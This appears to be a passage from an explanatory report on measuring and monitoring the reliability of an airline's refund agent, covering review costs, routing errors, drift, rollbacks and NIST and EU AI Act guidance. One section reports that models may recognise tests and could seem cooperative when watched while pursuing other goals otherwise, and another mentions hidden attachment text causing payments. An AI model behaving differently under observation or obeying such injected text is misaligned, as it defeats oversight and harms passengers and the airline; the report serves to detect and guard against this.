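Write f for the agent's failure rate, L for the cost of a failure, v for the cost of a review and H for the cost of having staff handle the request from the start. Reviewers make mistakes too, so let m be the share of wrong proposals they approve and e the share of right proposals they reject. If staff take over every rejected request, the expected cost per request is:

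| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| The agent acts alone | f L |
| Staff review each proposal | v + f (m L + (1 − m) H) + (1 − f) e H |
| Staff handle the request | H |

Suppose a failure costs $100 and a review costs $4. Reviewers approve 20% of wrong proposals and reject 5% of right ones. Handling a request takes $12 of staff time, and staff get 3% of requests wrong, so H is $15. These are the costs in each cell:

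| Cell | Agent alone | Reviewed | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and clear | $3.00 | $5.69 | $15.00 |
| Routine and ambiguous | $20.00 | $11.00 | $15.00 |
| Complex and clear | $25.00 | $12.56 | $15.00 |
| Complex and ambiguous | $60.00 | $23.50 | $15.00 |

The agent should act alone on routine, clear requests, and staff should handle complex, ambiguous ones without it. Review is cheapest for the two cells in between. This arrangement costs about $57,000 a week, compared with $99,000 if the agent handled everything alone and $150,000 if staff did.

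Each minimum success rate is the rate at which two options cost the same. With these numbers, the agent must succeed at least 93.1% of the time to act alone and at least 67.2% of the time for its proposals to be worth reviewing. If a failure cost $1,000, as it might with a large refund, the minimum for acting alone would be 99.2%.

The airline should compare the minimum with the lower end of the cell's interval. For 291 successes in 300 runs, the 95% interval is 94.4% to 98.4%, so routine, clear requests meet the minimum when a failure costs $100 but not when it costs $1,000. By the same interval, the estimated 210 weekly failures could be anywhere from about 110 to 390.

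A minimum calculated this way falls when reviewers miss more errors. If they approved half of all wrong proposals, the minimum for acting alone would drop to 89%, because review would be worth less. That minimum correctly identifies the cheaper option, but the airline may still be unable to tolerate the losses, so it should also limit the total number of failures per week and the worst single loss.

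#### Narrower permissions and refusal

Narrower permissions limit the harm from each failure, even if the agent fails just as often. The airline might cap refunds at $50 or let the agent issue only travel credit, which staff can cancel the next day. In October 2026, NIST published ten tenets for managing agents' identities. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets call for an agent's access to be minimal, temporary and revocable, and for people to be involved when the stakes rise. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. The airline's payment system would enforce the $50 cap, because the agent might ignore a cap that appeared only in its instructions.

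Taking away the payment tool doesn't remove every risk. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal decided a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline should therefore count wrong statements about money as failures even if the agent can't make payments.

The agent should refuse requests in cells where no success rate is good enough, such as refunds to a new bank account that appears only in an attachment. It also needs a working way to hand over the request, or the passenger will try again with different wording.

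Companies rely heavily on such limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, in 26 fields, between April and November 2025. They named reliability as their biggest challenge in development, and 74% relied primarily on people to evaluate the agents' work. The survey also found that 68% of the agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, as cited in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026). It found that 66% of deployed agents can take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for a review, though an agent chatting with a passenger often has less time.

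### What reviewers miss

In the example, reviewers see 600 wrong proposals a week from the two middle cells and approve 120 of them. The agent also fails on 210 requests a week that it handles alone, so 330 of its failures still reach passengers.

The airline has to measure m and e for its own staff. It can slip proposals it knows are wrong into the review queue, in a copy of the system that can't pay anyone. If reviewers approve 20 of 100 such proposals, the true approval rate is probably between 13% and 29%. The airline can also include proposals it knows are right, to measure how often reviewers reject good work. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted.

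Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, among the conditions that let failures through. The problem may get worse as the agent improves, because a reviewer who finds an error in every fifth proposal has more reason to look closely than one who finds an error in every 33rd. Errors planted to test reviewers should therefore be about as rare as real ones, even though the test then takes longer.

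Reviewers also have limited time. At five minutes each, 2,700 reviews a week take 225 hours, the work of about six full-time employees. If a storm doubles the number of requests, the same six people have half as much time for each and will probably miss more errors. The airline should decide beforehand whether requests will wait in a queue on such days.

### Requests in the wrong cell

If the agent acts alone only on routine, clear requests and the harness sorts every request correctly, the agent causes 210 unreviewed failures a week. The other 3,000 requests have an average failure rate of 26%. If the harness misclassifies 10% of them as routine and clear, and these fail at the average rate, they add 300 × 26% = 78 unreviewed failures, for a total of 288.

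The true number could be higher, because the routing mistakes may not be random. For example, a request from a passenger with two bookings looks routine if it is written as one simple sentence. If all 300 misrouted requests were complex and ambiguous, they would add 180 failures, for a total of 390.

The success rate on requests the agent handles alone is a poor warning of this problem, since 288 failures in 7,300 requests lower it only from 97% to 96.1%. The problem is easier to detect by having an employee relabel a random sample. About 4% of the 7,300 requests are in the wrong cell, so a sample of 500 should contain about 20 misplaced requests.

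The airline can also send doubtful cases to review. Reviewing a routine, clear request costs $2.69 more than letting the agent act alone, while reviewing an average request from the other cells saves about $13. Review is therefore better when a request has more than about a 17% chance of belonging in another cell.

### When the profile stops holding

Pan and colleagues treat evidence of reliability as something that expires when the model, the documents it draws on, or its tools change. Other causes leave the agent exactly as it was:

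| Cause | Sign in live data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Changed task mix | The cells' shares of requests move | Recalculate the average and the staff needed for review |
| Silent change of model or service | Saved test requests fail more often, or the agent's habits change | Restore the old version or tighten the limits |
| Untested cells | Requests fit no tested cell | Send them to staff and write tests from them |
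| Agent recognizes tests | Live results are worse than test results in the same cell | Build tests from real requests and rely more on live checks |
| Optimization against the test | Test results improve while live results don't | Test on new requests that the developers haven't seen |

The airline can check several of these signs only if it knows how often the agent succeeds in live use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that the correct answers needed to grade a system are often late, costly or unavailable once it is in use. Their report for NIST draws on a literature review and three workshops. Complaints are a poor substitute, because a passenger who receives too large a refund seldom complains. The airline should have staff grade a random sample of all finished runs each week.

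#### Changed task mix

Suppose a new contact form no longer asks for the booking number, and 10% of all requests move from routine and clear to routine and ambiguous. Failures then rise from 990 to 1,160 a week, although the agent is as reliable as before in every cell. Writing w′ and r′ for the new values, the airline can split the change in the average into two parts:

R′ − R = Σ (w′_c − w_c) r_c + Σ w′_c (r′_c − r_c)

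The first sum is the effect of the new mix, here −1.7 points. The second is the effect of changes within cells, here zero. Putting the booking number back on the form would fix the problem in the example, but a new model wouldn't.

The airline can see the shares as soon as requests arrive, before anyone grades a run. With 10,000 requests a week, chance moves a 15% share by only about 0.4 percentage points, although school holidays and storms will move it further. If the second sum is negative and the agent hasn't changed, the requests in a cell may have become harder, and the airline needs new tests for that cell.

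#### Silent changes of model or service

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that serve its Claude models. From August 5, 2025, one fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine adjustment on August 29, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4.

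The damage varied by provider and by user. On Amazon Bedrock, the share of misrouted requests never rose above 0.18%. Some users were affected more than others because once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users had complained since early August, but the company couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Faults that affect few requests are hard to find because they barely change the average success rate. If an agent's success rate fell from 97% to 50% on misrouted requests, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average by only 0.4 points, whereas misrouting 16% would lower it by 7.5. Several failures in one conversation would signal a problem sooner than the average would. Anthropic's remedies included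 using more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems customers use.

Six months later, the quality of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, dropped because of changes to the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives these dates for 2026:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
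| A bug deleted earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| New instruction to keep messages short | April 16 to 20 | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic had tested the new instruction for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation it ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. Customers who used the same models through their own harnesses weren't affected, so staying on the same model version would not have protected Claude Code users.

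An outsider found signs of the decline in ordinary logs. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching the code first toward editing it first. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but doesn't confirm everything in her report. An airline could track how often its agent opens the fare rules before it pays a refund. A sudden fall would warn staff of a possible problem before they had graded any runs.

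*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, also lists instability after model updates among its six challenges. Another is unreliable evaluation results, which make the instability harder to notice. Most of the people interviewed worked at large technology companies, and a smaller firm probably has fewer ways to check an update.

Rerunning a fixed set of saved requests is the most direct way to detect a silent change. Suppose the airline reruns 200 routine, clear requests every day. At a success rate of 97%, it should expect six failures a day. If it raises an alarm at 13 or more failures in a day, and the runs are independent, it will get a false alarm about once every four months. It will take an average of two or three days to detect a drop to 94%, but 17 days to detect a drop to 96%. At $0.50 a run, this costs $100 a day.

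#### Untested cells

The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. In a reliability profile, resuming such a session would be a load condition, and a tester could easily have left it out.

Resumed conversations are common for an airline because passengers put their phones away and come back later. The harness should count requests that fall outside every tested cell, including those with unusual lengths, languages or tools. If one kind becomes frequent, the airline's staff can handle those requests while testers use them to build a new cell.

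#### Agents that recognize a test

Rao and colleagues cite work in which models detected that they were being evaluated, and so may behave differently in use. They also cite a warning that a model could appear cooperative when it is likely to be watched and pursue other goals when it isn't. How much this affects ordinary customer service is unknown.

Suppose the airline's agent skipped the identity check in none of 300 test runs but in 6 of 300 live runs that staff graded. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The airline can replay those 300 live requests in the test environment. If the agent now checks everyone's identity, the requests aren't the cause. The agent may have recognized the test, or the test system may differ from the live one in some other way. Many Anthropic staff, for instance, were using a different build of Claude Code from the one the public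 had.

The airline can make its tests harder to recognize by using real tickets, with their typos and odd formatting, and realistic booking records. Grading live runs is the stronger safeguard, because if staff choose the sample only after the runs have finished, nothing during a run can indicate whether it will be checked.

#### Optimization against the test

Participants in the NIST workshops raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being informative once people use it as a target. This can happen without cheating. Suppose a vendor tries 20 versions of its instructions on the same 200 requests, and every version has a true success rate of 97%. On average, the best version will score about 99% by chance. If the vendor also rewrites the instructions after each failure, the instructions will gradually become suited to those 200 requests and few others.

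The airline should keep some test requests secret from everyone who adjusts the agent, and regularly replace them with new ones from the ticket archive. NIST has launched a similar program for AI models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the program tests models on data they have not been exposed to, starting with models that handle both images and text.

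Live measures can become targets too. If the airline rewards its vendor for fewer complaints, the vendor could earn the reward by making the agent more charming when it wrongly refuses a refund. Random grading is harder to manipulate this way, as long as the vendor doesn't do the grading.

### Recovering from a failure

The harm from a sudden decline depends on how long it lasts:

extra failures = increase in failure rate × requests per day × days until the fault is gone

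If the success rate on routine, clear requests falls from 97% to 90%, the agent causes 70 extra failures a day. Over 15 days, which is how long the idle-session bug lasted, that adds up to 1,050. The daily test of 200 requests would almost certainly detect the drop on the first day. If the airline could return to the old version that evening, it would have only about 70 extra failures.

Pan and colleagues therefore add recoverability to the properties that testers should measure. It includes the average time to detect a failure, the average time to repair it, and how often a rollback to the previous version succeeds. An airline can measure these in a drill by secretly installing faulty instructions in a test copy of its agent and timing how long staff take to find and remove them.

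A rollback requires the old harness, instructions and model version. If the vendor has already withdrawn the old model, the airline needs another plan. Reviewing all 7,000 routine requests would take another 583 hours a week, which six reviewers can't provide. Lowering the refund cap and letting requests above it wait would be more realistic. A rollback also doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out, which is another reason to prefer actions that staff can reverse.

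A repair also changes the agent, so the airline has to check whether it worked. It has to compare failures per 1,000 requests in each cell, because the number of failures also depends on how many requests the agent handles. Pan and colleagues give an example from self-driving cars, using data from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo recorded 224 events in which a car left autonomous mode, compared with 58 for Zoox, but its rate was lower, at 0.083 events per 1,000 miles compared with 0.593.

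Failures also tend to cluster, as when one misread fare rule affects many passengers. The usual standard error for counts is then too small. Pan and colleagues multiply it by √φ, where φ is about 1 if events are independent and larger if they cluster. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but φ was 2.03, and the corrected trend was indistinguishable from zero. If the airline's failures fell from 210 one week to 180 the next, the drop would be 1.5 standard errors without clustering and 1.1 with φ = 2. The airline should wait for more weeks of data before declaring the repair a success.

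Pan and colleagues recommend that companies write a reliability case before they give an agent more autonomy. This document states the agent's function, the conditions of use, what counts as a failure, the evidence, the monitoring, and the events that require new tests. They would limit early use to tasks that a person confirms, and block irreversible actions until the controls have been shown to work in the field. They acknowledge that most studies of agents' failures use simulated tasks or faults invented by researchers. Nobody has yet collected enough field data to say how much these controls improve reliability.

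In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents. The agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that companies using agents can apply them too. The practices include confirming that an incident is contained before agents resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

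The practices also cover near misses, which an airline could use to tighten its limits before it loses any money. However, they define an incident as a significant action that nobody instructed, and they count an attacker's instructions as instructions. Under this definition, a payment to a stranger can be an incident if the agent made it on its own initiative but not if hidden text in an attachment caused it, and the airline needs to record both kinds of payment.

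### What documentation rules require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making conditional reporting a legal duty, though only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers of these systems to supply instructions for use that state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures and any maintenance the system needs.

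Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. The systems must also withstand errors and faults as far as possible, and resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behavior.

A provider could meet much of this with a reliability profile, but the two articles don't prescribe one or specify how finely to divide the conditions, how many runs to make or how to report uncertainty. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a provider who follows the official standards will be presumed to comply, and that the EU postponed the high-risk rules partly to give its standards committee time to finish them.

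The postponement came with an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the application dates for the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 15:

| High-risk system | Articles 13 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
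| AI built into products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

An airline's refund agent probably falls into neither group, but an agent that screens the airline's job applicants would fall into the first. Even where the articles don't apply, a buyer can use the contract to ask a vendor for the same information.

In the United States, NIST's guidance on evaluations and agents is voluntary, and several of the documents are drafts or lists of open problems. NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026, on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), which covers tests of language models on fixed benchmarks. In its comment, Princeton objects that the draft concentrates on what models can do. It argues that accuracy alone isn't a sufficient goal for an evaluation and asks NIST to include reliability in the final version.

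Another NIST draft, the TEVV-Athlon framework, sets out four stages. As Pan and colleagues summarize them, evaluators state their objectives, build an evaluation for the particular context, take the measurements and then question the evidence. A test built for the context of use suits a reliability profile better than a general benchmark does.

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues divides the monitoring of systems in live use into six areas, including whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is stable and whether it is secure. It identifies baselines and thresholds for corrective action as a gap in current practice, so the airline has to choose its own, such as the alarm at 13 failures in 200.

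Guidance specifically on testing agents is thinner. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agents from its evaluation guide, although it says many of the guide's practices apply to them. For the extra problems agents raise, such as reliability and harness design, it refers readers to AI 800-2, to a protocol by METR, and to the metrics of Rabanser and colleagues. NIST began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists the initiative's priorities as industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, but does not include measuring how reliably agents do their jobs.
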